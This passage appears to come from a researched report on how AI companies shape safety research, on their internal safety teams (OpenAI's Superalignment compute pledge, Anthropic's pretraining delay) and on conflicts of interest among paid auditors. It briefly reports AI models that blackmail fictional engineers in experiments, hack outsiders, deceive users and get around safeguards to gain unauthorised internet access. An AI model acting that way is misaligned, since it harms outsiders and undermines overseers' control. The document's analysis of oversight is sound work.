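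Their figures also measure researchers' ties to companies rather than their choice of topics, so neither count shows that anyone dropped a research question. The broader count gives equal weight to a professor who once had a summer internship at Google and one whose whole laboratory depends on the company. Counting papers instead of people gives a much lower figure. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) found that 10% of papers at ten leading AI conferences from 2018 to 2022 acknowledged industry funding, while 51% acknowledged public or non-profit funding. This method may miss papers by companies' own staff, who have no grant to acknowledge.

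Research on social media provides better evidence, because it covers which topics get studied. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) examined 295 papers in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals, and found that 49% had an author with recent ties to Meta, Google, Microsoft or X. These ties were especially common in research on why people share false news, and rare in research on how the platforms spread information. A company worried about blame would presumably prefer research on its users to research on its product.

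Bak-Coleman and colleagues can't tell whether the companies changed what scientists studied or picked scientists who already shared their interests. A tenth of the authors received 79% of the support, measured in years. That would fit the second explanation, as in the invented example of the gene researchers. Either way, the companies' money went disproportionately to the safer question.

### What AI companies' safety research covers

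*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) counted 80 papers on safe AI development published by Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI from January 2022 to July 2024, and sorted them into 11 topics.

| Topic | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Training models better with human feedback | 39% |
| Interpretability (finding out how a model works inside) | 24% |
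| Robustness to unusual inputs and attacks | 13% |
| Tests for dangerous abilities or behaviour | 11% |
| Reducing models' tendency to seek power | 4% |
| Honesty | 4% |
| Safety by design (alternatives to today's methods) | 3% |
| Unlearning (removing dangerous knowledge) | 3% |
| Model organisms (simple models built to misbehave, for study) | 1% |
| Safety when several AI systems interact | 0% |
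| Control (limiting the harm a misaligned model can do) | 0% |

They also asked whether each kind of research would improve a company's reputation, help it comply with regulations or make its products more useful. Human feedback does all three, since it makes chatbots more helpful and less offensive. They expected companies to keep neglecting model organisms, interacting systems and safety by design. If several companies' systems cause an accident together, for example, it may be unclear who is to blame, so no single company gains much by preventing it.

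Commercial incentives don't explain everything in the table. Interpretability accounts for almost a quarter of the papers, yet few customers notice it and any profit from it is indirect. Delaney and colleagues suggest that Anthropic's values and history may better explain its large share.

The table is also out of date. Delaney and colleagues found no papers on control, but the extra monitoring that OpenAI took on in 2026 is a form of control. Anthropic's experiments with models that blackmail fictional engineers come close to research on model organisms. Even in 2024, the count of zero papers on interacting systems was misleading, because the search had missed some relevant Google DeepMind papers. It also missed everything the companies kept private.

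### Harms after release

All of these topics concern how companies develop a model. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, also looked for research on what happens once people are using it. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, written at five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. With the help of a language model, they identified 1,178 papers on safety and reliability and divided them into eight categories:

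- testing and evaluation
- alignment
- risks after release
- ethics and bias
- safety of AI agents
- interpretability
- policy and governance
- privacy and security

The companies' papers were concentrated in testing and alignment, and their attention to bias had declined.

Strauss and colleagues then searched all the generative AI papers for words related to high-risk uses and harms. Only 4% of the companies' papers and 6% of the universities' papers matched. Dividing their counts by each group's total output shows where the two differ.

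| Subject | University papers per 1,000 | Company papers per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 14.8 | 5.9 |
| Misinformation | 14.8 | 5.2 |
| Finance | 10.1 | 5.9 |
| Accuracy (such as invented facts and coding errors) | 7.8 | 15.7 |
| Flattery, persuasion and addiction | 4.5 | 3.9 |
| Audits and disclosure | 4.2 | 4.6 |

Companies published about a third as often as universities on misinformation but twice as often on accuracy. Commercial incentives could explain this, because customers pay for accurate answers while other people suffer much of the harm from misinformation. But those incentives should also lead companies to publish little on flattery or audits, and they published on both about as often as universities. Some of the company figures rest on fewer than ten papers, and a keyword search of titles and abstracts will miss relevant work.

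In *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences. Safety research grew from 0.5% of papers in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025, overtaking research on AI ethics. Only 11% of the safety papers mentioned harms that affect society directly, compared with 78% of the ethics papers, and eight of the 2,182 safety papers mentioned race.

Part of that gap comes from the classification, which put research on discrimination under ethics and research on misalignment or catastrophe under safety, so the ethics papers were bound to mention social harms more often. Silva's results show that the growth has been in work that seldom deals with these harms, but not that companies caused this, because the results don't separate papers by funder.

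### Extra money, closed models and other funders' interests

One defence of company funding is that it adds to the total amount of safety research. In Strauss and colleagues' data, 16% of the companies' papers were about safety, compared with 12% of the universities'. Another defence is that companies and universities may do better research together. *Investigating Industry–Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) cites research that found their joint papers were more likely to produce new and important knowledge.

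Extra money from companies does little harm if other researchers carry on as before, but they may not, because skilled people are scarce and some leave for the companies. Company spending can also free other funders to support other work. Delaney and colleagues recommend that governments and charities consider what companies will fund anyway and spread their own money across different topics.

This defence doesn't help with the sugar case. The foundation's $12,000 over several years was trivial compared with the National Caries Program's initial $6 million budget. If the industry did change the agenda, it did so mainly by advising a public funder, which a count of its grants would have missed.

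Another defence is that companies have to do much of the research because they hold the newest models and the records of how people use them. This is often true, although Delaney and colleagues note that academics can improve interpretability methods on smaller models. Control of the models and records also gives companies influence over researchers they don't fund. A university researcher who can't get chat records will study something else, which may be one reason universities also publish so little on harms after release. According to Strauss and colleagues, companies that do share data with academics often require approval before publication.

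Strauss and colleagues propose treating such records somewhat like data on financial trades. Approved academics would get limited samples with private details protected, accredited auditors would see more under confidentiality agreements, and regulators could demand the rest. Companies would need some legal protection, because the records might be used against them in court.

Public and philanthropic funders have agendas too. Coefficient Giving provided roughly 70% of the charitable money in Manifund's figures for 2025. It gives away its shares in AI companies to avoid a financial conflict. Its staff can still misjudge which topics matter, though, and few other funders are large enough to correct the mistake. The OpenAI Foundation has a more direct conflict because it owns a large stake in OpenAI.

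Beliefs can also shape a research agenda, even when no one has a financial interest in it. Strauss and colleagues partly blame a philosophy focused on human extinction, which they think spread through the companies and then into university centres. If they are right, replacing company money with money from people who share that philosophy would change little. People who hold this philosophy have a serious reply. Silva quotes Max Tegmark, a founder of the Future of Life Institute, who said that once everyone is extinct, all the other issues "cease to even matter". The strength of this argument depends on how likely extinction is, which we can't determine by counting papers.

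Critics of the companies also have funders. Strauss and colleagues received support from the Omidyar Network and two other foundations. Abdalla and Abdalla recount that Google once dismissed a campaign group's criticism because the group was funded by Oracle, which had an interest in hurting Google. A funder's motive is a reason to check research carefully, but it doesn't make the research wrong.

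### Who chooses the projects

The source of the money often matters less than who decides how to spend it.

| Who chooses | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| People working for the industry | Council for Tobacco Research | They can reject any unwelcome question |
| Officials who consult the industry | National Caries Program | The industry can help write the list of topics |
| Officials with a programme of their own | Britain's Safeguarded AI | A few officials may bet on the wrong idea |
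| A foundation's staff | Coefficient Giving | One set of views can dominate |
| Students and their supervisors | University fellowships | They may lack access to models and data |

Safeguarded AI is a £59 million government programme to develop mathematical proof that an AI system's risk stays below a set limit. It puts public money into safety by design, an area the companies mostly didn't fund, judging by the fact that it made up only 3% of their papers.

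Fellowships pay for a person instead of a project, which can let the university choose the research question. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) quotes a policy manager whose non-profit funds student fellowships. The manager worries that much of the evidence about models comes from companies with a business interest in making the models look "extremely robust".

Abdalla and Abdalla raise the possibility of letting companies give only to national funding bodies or whole departments, not to individual researchers. Britain's Alignment Project, which pools company and charitable money at a government institute, is close to this model. This model makes it harder for a company to reward a friendly professor. But the National Caries Program was a public body spending public money, so such a scheme also needs to keep donors from drafting the priorities.

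Having several independent funders provides some insurance against one of them neglecting a topic. After the dental institute neglected the food test, the American Dental Association's foundation paid for most of the research on it. In 1985 experts agreed on a method, with industry input, but only for supporting claims that a food was safe for teeth, and parents still had no label warning them which snacks were harmful.

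### How far the sugar parallel holds

The parallel is closest for harms that a company can measure and outsiders can't. A company with millions of chat records could study how often its chatbot encourages bad decisions or makes lonely users more dependent on it. If it found such a harm, kept the result private and refused to share its data with independent researchers, it would be acting much as the sugar industry did. None of the AI studies described here had access to internal files like Adams's that could show whether this has happened.

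The comparison with the sugar industry is much weaker for catastrophic risks. By 1950 the industry knew that sugar damaged teeth, and most dentists agreed that people should eat less of it. There is no such agreement about how likely an AI catastrophe is, or whether preventing one deserves more money than preventing discrimination or bad medical advice. Whether the companies' focus on alignment seems sensible or a distraction depends on how likely someone thinks a catastrophe is. Companies that publish experiments in which their own models resort to blackmail are also drawing attention to a danger, whereas the sugar industry tried to avoid doing so.

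The two industries are more alike in the remedies they prefer. The sugar industry wanted research that would let people keep eating sugar, and most of the topics in Delaney and colleagues' table would let people keep using more powerful AI. Such research can still be useful, as fluoride and sealants protected millions of teeth. The failure in 1971 was that almost nobody got money to study the alternative. In AI, the alternative would be research on when people shouldn't use a model, or when a company shouldn't build one. Delaney and colleagues looked only at technical work on developing AI safely, so their 11 topics can't show how much of this alternative research companies fund.

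## Safety teams inside AI companies

A company that funds outside researchers can influence which questions they ask, but it has much more control over the researchers it employs. It sets its safety team's budget, approves what the team publishes and decides whether to act on the findings. In return, the researchers get to work on the newest models alongside the people who build them. Critics fear that the company benefits most from this arrangement, because it hires people who might otherwise have opposed it.

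### Co-option in the Tennessee Valley

Congress created the Tennessee Valley Authority in 1933 to build dams, generate electricity, make fertilizer and develop one of the poorest parts of the US. The authority had powerful enemies, and it promised to work through local people and institutions. In *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949), the sociologist Philip Selznick examined who really took part. He defined co-option as absorbing new people into an organisation's leadership or policymaking to avert a threat to its stability or existence.

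Selznick described formal and informal co-option at the Tennessee Valley Authority. In formal co-option, an organisation gives people visible positions and some responsibility for its decisions, but no power over them. For example, farmers in the valley joined local associations that helped run the authority's fertilizer tests, but other people had designed the programme. In informal co-option, the organisation gives a group that could hurt it a real share in its decisions, usually without announcing this. The authority left much of its farm policy to the state agricultural colleges and their allies in the American Farm Bureau Federation, which mainly represented better-off farmers. These groups then defended the authority in Washington.

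In return for their support, the authority gave up a policy of keeping wide strips of land around its reservoirs in public ownership and sided against other federal agencies that were trying to help poorer farmers.

People who join an organisation can therefore change it, as the farm groups did. Critics of AI companies, however, usually have formal co-option in mind, where a safety researcher gets a title, a salary and a mention in the launch announcement, but the company does what it would have done anyway.

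### Signs of real influence

An organisation chart shows only that a safety team exists. Four other kinds of evidence help to show whether the team has a say in decisions, much as the power test does for ethics offices.

| Sign of influence | Why it matters | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| The team's budget survives a shortage | Any company can be generous with chips that nobody else wants | A protected budget can pay for useless work |
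| The team can delay a release | Product managers have to deal with its objections | A team that gets problems fixed early may never need to use this right |
| Its members can publish bad news | Outsiders learn things the company might prefer to hide | Some secrecy is reasonable, and candour can also be good publicity |
| Its findings have changed decisions | This is the most direct evidence of power | The company may have had other reasons for the change |

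Outsiders can rarely check any of these. The budget is the easiest to check if the company has promised a specific amount, as OpenAI did in 2023.

### OpenAI's 20% pledge

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment to work out how to control AI systems much more intelligent than people. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist, led it with Jan Leike, the head of alignment. The team gave itself four years to solve the problem. It planned to build an AI system about as good at alignment research as a human, and then use vast amounts of compute to scale up that system's work.

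For this purpose OpenAI promised "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reports that nobody told the team whether to expect 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or almost nothing until the fourth. The pledge covered only compute that OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so it would shrink as a share of the total whenever the company bought more.

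An example shows how much the wording matters. Suppose a company has 100 units of compute in the first year and doubles its supply every year, for a total of 1,500 units over four years.

| What "20%" means | Share in year 1 | Share in year 4 | Share over four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 units every year | 20% | 2.5% | 5.3% |
| 20 units spread evenly over four years | 5% | 0.6% | 1.3% |
| 20% of all compute, as the company grows | 20% | 20% | 20% |

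Most people who heard the announcement probably imagined something like the last row. A company could keep the promise in the middle row with a fifteenth as much compute.

### What the team received

Six people familiar with the team told Kahn that it never got close to 20%. Its compute came from OpenAI's ordinary budget, which managers reviewed every quarter. Researchers could ask for more between reviews, but managers routinely refused the team's requests. In December 2023 the team published experiments in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one. One of Kahn's sources said the shortage had held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

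In November 2023 OpenAI's board, which included Sutskever, fired the chief executive, Sam Altman. The staff rebelled and Altman returned within days, but Sutskever never came back to work. Five of Kahn's sources said the team's shortage of compute got worse after this, and Kahn reports that Sutskever was the only team member with enough standing to win arguments over compute. Another source said the problem had existed from the beginning. If the five are right, the team's compute budget depended on one man's position in the company, despite OpenAI's public promise.

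Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024. Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI then disbanded the team and reassigned its roughly 25 remaining members. A former researcher cited in *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) said that by August nearly half of OpenAI's staff working on the safety of future, human-level AI had left. In September Saunders (2024), another former employee, told a Senate committee that the team's leaders and many of its key researchers had resigned after struggling to get the resources they needed.

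Kahn's sources were anonymous, and people who lose a dispute over resources may describe it unfairly. But Leike said publicly that his team had struggled to get compute, and OpenAI didn't respond to Kahn's request for comment. The company could resolve the question by publishing how much compute the team used.

### OpenAI's account

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, thanked Leike and said the company had to keep strengthening its safety work to match the stakes of each new model. They put more emphasis on testing models in development than on theories about controlling future ones. Someone could reasonably and sincerely believe that using computing power to test next year's model reduces risk more than using it on a problem that might not arise for ten years.

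In the summer of 2024, a group of senators asked in a letter whether OpenAI would honour its pledge (Office of Senator Schatz, 2024). The company replied that it would devote 20% of its computing resources to safety-related research over several years (BNN Bloomberg, 2024). Altman then posted that the commitment was to "safety efforts across the entire company" (NDTV).

In its 2023 announcement, OpenAI said it expected many teams to contribute, which partly supports him. But it promised the compute for one problem, aligning superintelligent systems, and said the new team's work would be in addition to existing efforts to make products like ChatGPT safer. If OpenAI now counts those efforts toward the 20%, it has changed what the promise was for.

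OpenAI might also say that it hadn't yet broken the pledge when the team closed, because only ten months of its four years had passed. That is fair, but it does little to justify how OpenAI treated the team, which couldn't plan its research around compute that might arrive in 2027.

The case resembles formal co-option in its results. OpenAI gained attention and recruits from the announcement, and the team lost out when chips were short. There is no good evidence that anyone planned this. Managers may have meant what they said in July 2023 and then found that every other team wanted the same chips. But a company promises a fixed share so that the money or compute will be available even when other teams want it.

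### OpenAI's safety teams since then

OpenAI has continued to reorganise its safety staff. In July 2026 it merged safety and research under one vice-president, and its head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, left (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*). The next month the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes this, saying the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

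Merging a safety team with a development team can help if it includes safety researchers in training decisions that they used to hear about afterwards. It can also leave one manager responsible for both the launch date and the people who might object to it. Holmstrom and Milgrom's advice to separate measurable tasks from other tasks is a reason not to merge, but safety staff in a separate department may be easier to ignore.

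OpenAI has also paused or delayed its own training twice in 2026. Altman said a July security breach had forced a pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In September the company delayed training its most powerful models after an internal model got around safeguards and gained unauthorised internet access, as Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. Both were real changes to important decisions, but each followed an alarming incident, so they don't show whether the safety staff could have obtained a delay beforehand.

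### The argument that policy talent goes to waste

Some people who worry about advanced AI think that their allies should stop taking policy jobs at AI companies. They argue as follows:

1. Frontier AI is so expensive that only large technology companies and investors seeking a profit can pay for it.
2. These backers can force a company to maximise profit, whatever its charter says, because they can take their money and chips elsewhere.
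3. A company that maximises profit won't keep paying policy staff to propose rules that would hurt it.
4. The policy staff therefore become lobbyists, although officials and safety advocates trust them more than they would trust lobbyists for an oil company.
5. These people would do more good in government or at independent organisations.

A safety team can be co-opted without anyone being dishonest. An employee who wants to keep their salary, shares and some influence may stop suggesting things their boss would reject.

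The argument does not extend to technical safety research. Companies want AI that does what customers ask, so their interests often match the public's on technical questions.

Frontier AI clearly needs enormous sums of money. Anthropic raised $81 billion when it sold shares to the public in November 2026, the largest such sale on record, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026).

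The power of investors is less certain. Some people cite Altman's return to OpenAI in 2023 as evidence of it, because Microsoft, the company's main backer, had offered jobs to him and any staff who followed. But the offer threatened the board only because most of the staff were willing to leave. Employees therefore have a lot of power when they act together, although in this case they used it against a board that included the head of the Superalignment team.

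The evidence on what policy staff can propose is mixed. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces an exchange between Amodei and a critic, Nathan Calvin. Amodei says Anthropic argued for a stronger version of California's SB 53 than the one that passed, at a time when supporting regulation was politically risky. Calvin's complaints include the company's draft federal bill and a letter to Congress about incidents in which Claude had hacked outsiders. The letter blamed a misconfiguration rather than misaligned goals, and Anthropic later walked it back. Amodei accepts that the company could have handled both the bill and the letter better.

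Anthropic's policy staff can apparently support some rules that cost the company money. But they work within limits the company sets, and officials should check their proposals as carefully as any other company's. Outside critics can change those limits. The October draft would have overridden some state laws, but Amodei wrote in November that states should be free to go further than federal law in most areas.

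### Who would take the job instead?

Whether talent goes to waste depends partly on who would take the job instead. Suppose a policy researcher would do 10 units of good at an AI company and 12 at a think tank. The company's second choice for the job would do 4 units, and the think tank's would do 9. She adds 6 units by joining the company and only 3 by joining the think tank, so she should join the company.

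If the company blocks every proposal that would cost it money, she and her replacement would each do 1 unit of good there. She would then add nothing by joining, and the think tank would be the better choice. The argument is therefore strongest where a company tightly controls its policy staff. Applicants could ask which of the team's proposals the company's product managers opposed, and what happened to those proposals.

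The exception for technical work is too generous. Superalignment was a technical team, and it still lost the competition for chips, partly because its research was unlikely to improve a product soon. Companies have less commercial reason to pay for research on dangers that no customer has encountered.

### Reasons to work inside

A researcher at an AI company can study a model months before outsiders know it exists, and can suggest changes while they are still easy to make. An outsider who finds the same flaw after release has to persuade the company to withdraw or retrain a model that people already use.

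Staff can also change what other companies do. When candidates join Anthropic because of some responsible policy, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down, a practice he calls the "Race to the Top". He says that once a few have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the policy. *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026), a critique of the company, grants that Anthropic has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices and that commercial success helps it influence policy.

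Amodei admits that this works best for the leading company, and that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026) objects in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic therefore draws its rivals into two races, one toward better practices and one toward superintelligence. This is a bad trade if, as he thinks, even the industry's best practices are inadequate. The trade looks better to someone who believes, as Amodei does, that careful engineering can make the risk very small.

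Employees sometimes press their companies in public. In 2026, staff at several AI companies signed a petition, "Pacing the Frontier", which called for coordination on slowing AI development. Anthropic said that many of its employees and some of its senior leaders had signed. That September, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that capabilities must advance more slowly so that work on preventing risks could keep up. The order of events suggests that the staff had some influence, though Amodei says that the speed of recent progress helped convince him.

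People inside can also warn the public. Much of what outsiders know about Superalignment came from Leike, Saunders and six sources cited by Kahn. But Leike and Saunders spoke freely only after resigning, and Kahn's sources stayed anonymous because they feared losing their jobs or shares. OpenAI had required departing staff to sign agreements that let it take back shares they had already earned if they criticised the company. Altman said he hadn't known about this term and that OpenAI had never used it. On July 31, 2024, OpenAI told the senators who had asked about the 20% pledge that it wouldn't enforce agreements barring staff from criticising it, except where the company had also promised not to criticise them. The next day, US senator Grassley (2024) wrote to Altman about the company's restrictions on staff, citing a report that whistleblowers had accused it of illegally preventing them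 from raising safety risks.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from teams that make its models more capable to alignment and related projects, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026).

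Anthropic had separately stopped the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, the software that detects dangerous requests. It had also restricted its own staff's use of one model while it strengthened its monitoring. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Amodei describing these delays as costly.

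The delay is hard to reconcile with the view that investors force AI companies to maximise profit. Anthropic announced it 11 days after its shares began trading, when it had strong reason to please its new shareholders. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

If we count every sacrifice as an investment that will pay for itself by preventing a scandal or attracting customers, no evidence could refute the claim about profit. It is more useful to ask how large a sacrifice investors will tolerate. They have tolerated this delay so far, but that is little evidence of whether they would tolerate a delay of a year.

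It is also hard to know how much Anthropic gave up. StanislavKrym (2026) quoted the announcement in a forum post, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, and one reader asked whether it was "safety-washing". Perhaps the company had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another reader replied that an employee would probably expose such a trick. That is plausible, but outsiders can't check without seeing Anthropic's training schedule.

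### A costly measure with a small effect

In a model built by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, though the group thinks this estimate is slightly too low (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). Anthropic also said it would try waiting 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve later ones, and Amodei proposed a law requiring a wait of 60 to 90 days.

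| Measure | Estimated median delay |
|---|---|
| Pretraining starts six weeks late, once | 2 to 3 days until dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait for each new model | About 2 weeks until AI can fully automate AI research, and 4 weeks until it can do nearly all white-collar work |
| 60 to 90-day wait for each new model | About 2 months and 3.5 to 5 months until the same two points |

The estimates for the waiting periods assume that companies keep them in place throughout a period of very rapid progress. All the figures are uncertain and depend on the group's view of how AI speeds up its own development.

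The six-week delay has so little effect because Anthropic's other research continues. Its staff can still run smaller experiments and find better training methods to use on the model that starts training in January. That model may therefore be more capable than one that started in November, which would make up for much of the lost time. A waiting period slows the research itself, because it keeps each new model from helping to build its successor.

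The cost of a safety measure is good evidence of how much a company cares about safety, because a company that cared only about appearances would choose something cheaper. But cost is a poor guide to how much safer people are, since a company can spend heavily on one risk and neglect another.

Whether the delay is cosmetic depends on what people believe it achieved. If the model is right, the delay moved dangerous AI only 2 to 3 days further away, not six weeks. But Amodei's stated aims were better security and alignment, which that estimate doesn't measure. If Anthropic's weights are much harder to steal by January, the delay may have reduced risk considerably without slowing AI at all. Reassigning the 100 employees could matter more than postponing training, particularly if they stay in their new jobs after training starts.

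Commenting on earlier slowdowns in September, former OpenAI employee Steven Adler told Fortune (2026) that they were a good first step, but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of case-by-case decisions. Anthropic has since given evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture access to its models similar to what an employee has. With enough access to the company's plans as well, the evaluators could find out whether security improved by January and whether the company had really been ready to start training in November.

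## Auditors paid by the companies they audit

In September 2026, six AI companies promised the White House they would hire outside auditors. Other industries have relied on outside audits for decades, and some of those audits failed badly even though no one forged a result.

### How an honest audit becomes too kind

Suppose an AI company wants a report on how often its model gives dangerous answers. It might get one like this:

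1. The company asks three audit firms how they would run the test, and hires the one whose method suits its model best.
2. It agrees on a fee and a scope. A low fee pays for only a few days' work, and a narrow scope leaves out the risk that most worries its own staff.
3. It decides which models, records and employees the auditor sees.
4. The auditor gets a borderline result a month before the contract comes up for renewal, and gives the company the benefit of the doubt.

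Choosing the auditor can mislead people even without the other three steps, and even if nobody lies. Suppose the model really gives 4 dangerous answers per 1,000, and honest firms' estimates vary around that figure with a standard deviation of 1. A company that collects three estimates and publishes the lowest will report about 3.2 on average. If the firms' methods differ more, so that the standard deviation is 2, it will report about 2.3. The economists Vasiliki Skreta and Laura Veldkamp made a similar argument about credit ratings in 2009. They argued that when a security is harder to judge, honest ratings of it differ more, so its seller gains more by shopping around. The same reasoning would apply to AI models, which are very hard to judge.

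Repeat business works differently, because it affects what the auditor writes. Let V be the profit the auditor expects from future work for the company, and p the extra chance of losing that work by writing a harsh report. Let d be the chance that someone exposes a soft report, and D what exposure would cost the auditor. A purely selfish auditor will be honest only if

dD ≥ pV.

If V is $5 million and p is 60%, a harsh report costs the auditor $3 million on average. If D is $20 million and d is 5%, a soft report costs only $1 million on average, so the auditor has a financial reason to write a soft one. A rule that stops the company from replacing its auditor would cut p to zero. Alternatively, an inspector who repeated some of the tests might raise d to 20%, and a soft report would then cost $4 million on average. In this example, either change would make a harsh report cost the auditor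 less than a soft one.

Most auditors aren't purely selfish, but they may not notice their own bias. In the *Harvard Business Review* in 2002, Max Bazerman, George Loewenstein and Don Moore described an experiment in which 139 professional auditors judged ambiguous accounts. Half imagined that the company had hired them, and half imagined working for an outside investor. The first group was about 30% more likely to approve the accounts, even though the imaginary client paid them nothing. The questionnaire left out the fear of being sued, which might make auditors more careful in a real audit, but it also left out the fee, which might make them more biased.

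Groups that test frontier models often depend on the companies more for access than for money. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, doesn't charge companies for its evaluations. When it tested GPT-5 in 2025, OpenAI's legal and communications staff still had to approve the report because METR had seen confidential information. In return, METR learned things about the model's training that it couldn't have worked out from tests alone.

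In late 2024 Epoch AI published FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, without revealing that OpenAI had paid for it and could see most of the problems. Epoch disclosed this in December, when OpenAI announced a high score, and later said that its contract had prevented it from doing so earlier. The score may have been sound, but until the disclosure readers had no reason to ask whether it was.

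### Independence, competence, access and standards

People often blame a bad audit on the auditor's lack of independence, when something else was missing.

| What is missing | What goes wrong | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | The auditor notices a problem and plays it down, or avoids looking for it | A change in who hires and pays |
| Competence | The auditor looks in the right place and misses the problem | Better training or different people |
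| Access | The auditor never sees the part of the system with the problem | A right to examine models, records and staff |
| A standard | The auditor finds the problem, but nobody has said whether it counts as a failure | An agreed limit |

A professor with no industry ties who tests a model only through its public website is independent but lacks access. An accounting firm with full internal records may not know what a dangerous biology answer looks like. An evaluator with independence, access and expertise may report that a model deceived its users in 2% of trials but be unable to say whether that rate is acceptable.

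Researchers can isolate the effect of independence by changing who pays auditors while keeping the auditors and the kind of work the same. If their reports change, they already had the skill, and their incentives were the problem. The Gujarat experiment came close to this. Most real failures have several causes, including those in the next two cases.

### Credit ratings before 2008

Credit rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. Investors used to pay for these ratings, but in the early 1970s the agencies began charging the companies whose bonds they rated.

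The economists John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie noticed that the two largest agencies had switched at different times, Moody's in 1970 and Standard & Poor's in 1974. Between those dates, Standard & Poor's gave lower ratings than Moody's to the same bonds. After it switched, its ratings rose to match Moody's. The increase came in bonds that promised larger fees or were of lower quality, where a conflict of interest would matter most.

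By 2006 the rating agencies were earning much of their income from securities that banks built out of thousands of home loans. A bank could get preliminary opinions from several agencies, adjust the mix of loans until it got the rating it wanted, and then pay the full fee only to the agencies whose ratings it used. A few banks arranged most of the deals, so an agency that upset one of them could lose a lot of business. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up to explain the crash, reported in 2011 that Moody's had given its top rating to 30 mortgage-related securities every working day in 2006. Moody's later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had given that rating in 2006.

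Both incompetence and the conflict of interest contributed to the agencies' failure. The agencies built their models on the assumption that house prices wouldn't fall steeply across the whole country at once, and many investors with no fees at stake believed the same. But John Griffin and Dragon Tang studied 916 securities built from pools of other debts and found that one leading agency often gave its top rating to a larger part of a deal than its own main model supported. The adjustments were largest for deals where the model supported the smallest top-rated share, and the deals with the largest adjustments later did worse. Trust in a bad model doesn't explain why the agency overruled it so often in the customer's favour.

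### Boeing's employees and the 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) doesn't have enough engineers to examine every part of every aircraft, so it lets some manufacturers' employees approve work on its behalf. At Boeing, these employees acted for the FAA, but Boeing paid them, decided their promotions and provided their office space.

The 737 MAX had a program called MCAS that could push the aircraft's nose down, and it relied on one sensor at a time. In October 2018 a wrong reading set it off on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia, and in March 2019 the same thing happened on an Ethiopian Airlines flight. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

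A 2020 report by a US House committee found that, years before the crashes, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator had taken more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and had judged the result catastrophic. Several of the Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew about this, but the committee found no evidence that any of them had told the agency. A whistleblower also gave the committee a 2016 internal survey in which 39% of the representatives who answered had perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

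This is good evidence that the representatives weren't independent, but the FAA also lacked information. Boeing made MCAS much more powerful during development, and important FAA officials didn't know. In 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA group that decides how much training airline pilots need, and agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion. A company that deceives the regulator can mislead an independent inspector too. The FAA had also handed over so much of the detailed work that few of its staff understood the whole system well enough to ask the right questions.

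Large US airlines had a very good safety record while delegation was in place. In the nine years before the Lion Air crash, accidents on these airlines killed one passenger. Congress therefore kept delegation when it rewrote the law in December 2020, but it gave the FAA a say over who serves as a representative and made it illegal for managers to interfere with representatives' work.

### The Gujarat experiment

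The best evidence on auditors' incentives comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Under a 1996 court order, the plants with the greatest potential to pollute must have an outside auditor measure their emissions and report to the state pollution board. The plants chose and paid the auditors.

Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the board to test a different system in 2009 and 2010, and published the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Their sample was 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. A lottery put 233 of them under new rules and left the other 240 under the old ones. For the 233 plants, the new system worked as follows:

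1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. A common pool paid every auditor the same fee, which was high enough to cover a proper audit and leave a modest profit.
3. Independent engineers returned to a random sample of plants and repeated the measurements. Auditors didn't know in advance which ones.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings had proved accurate.

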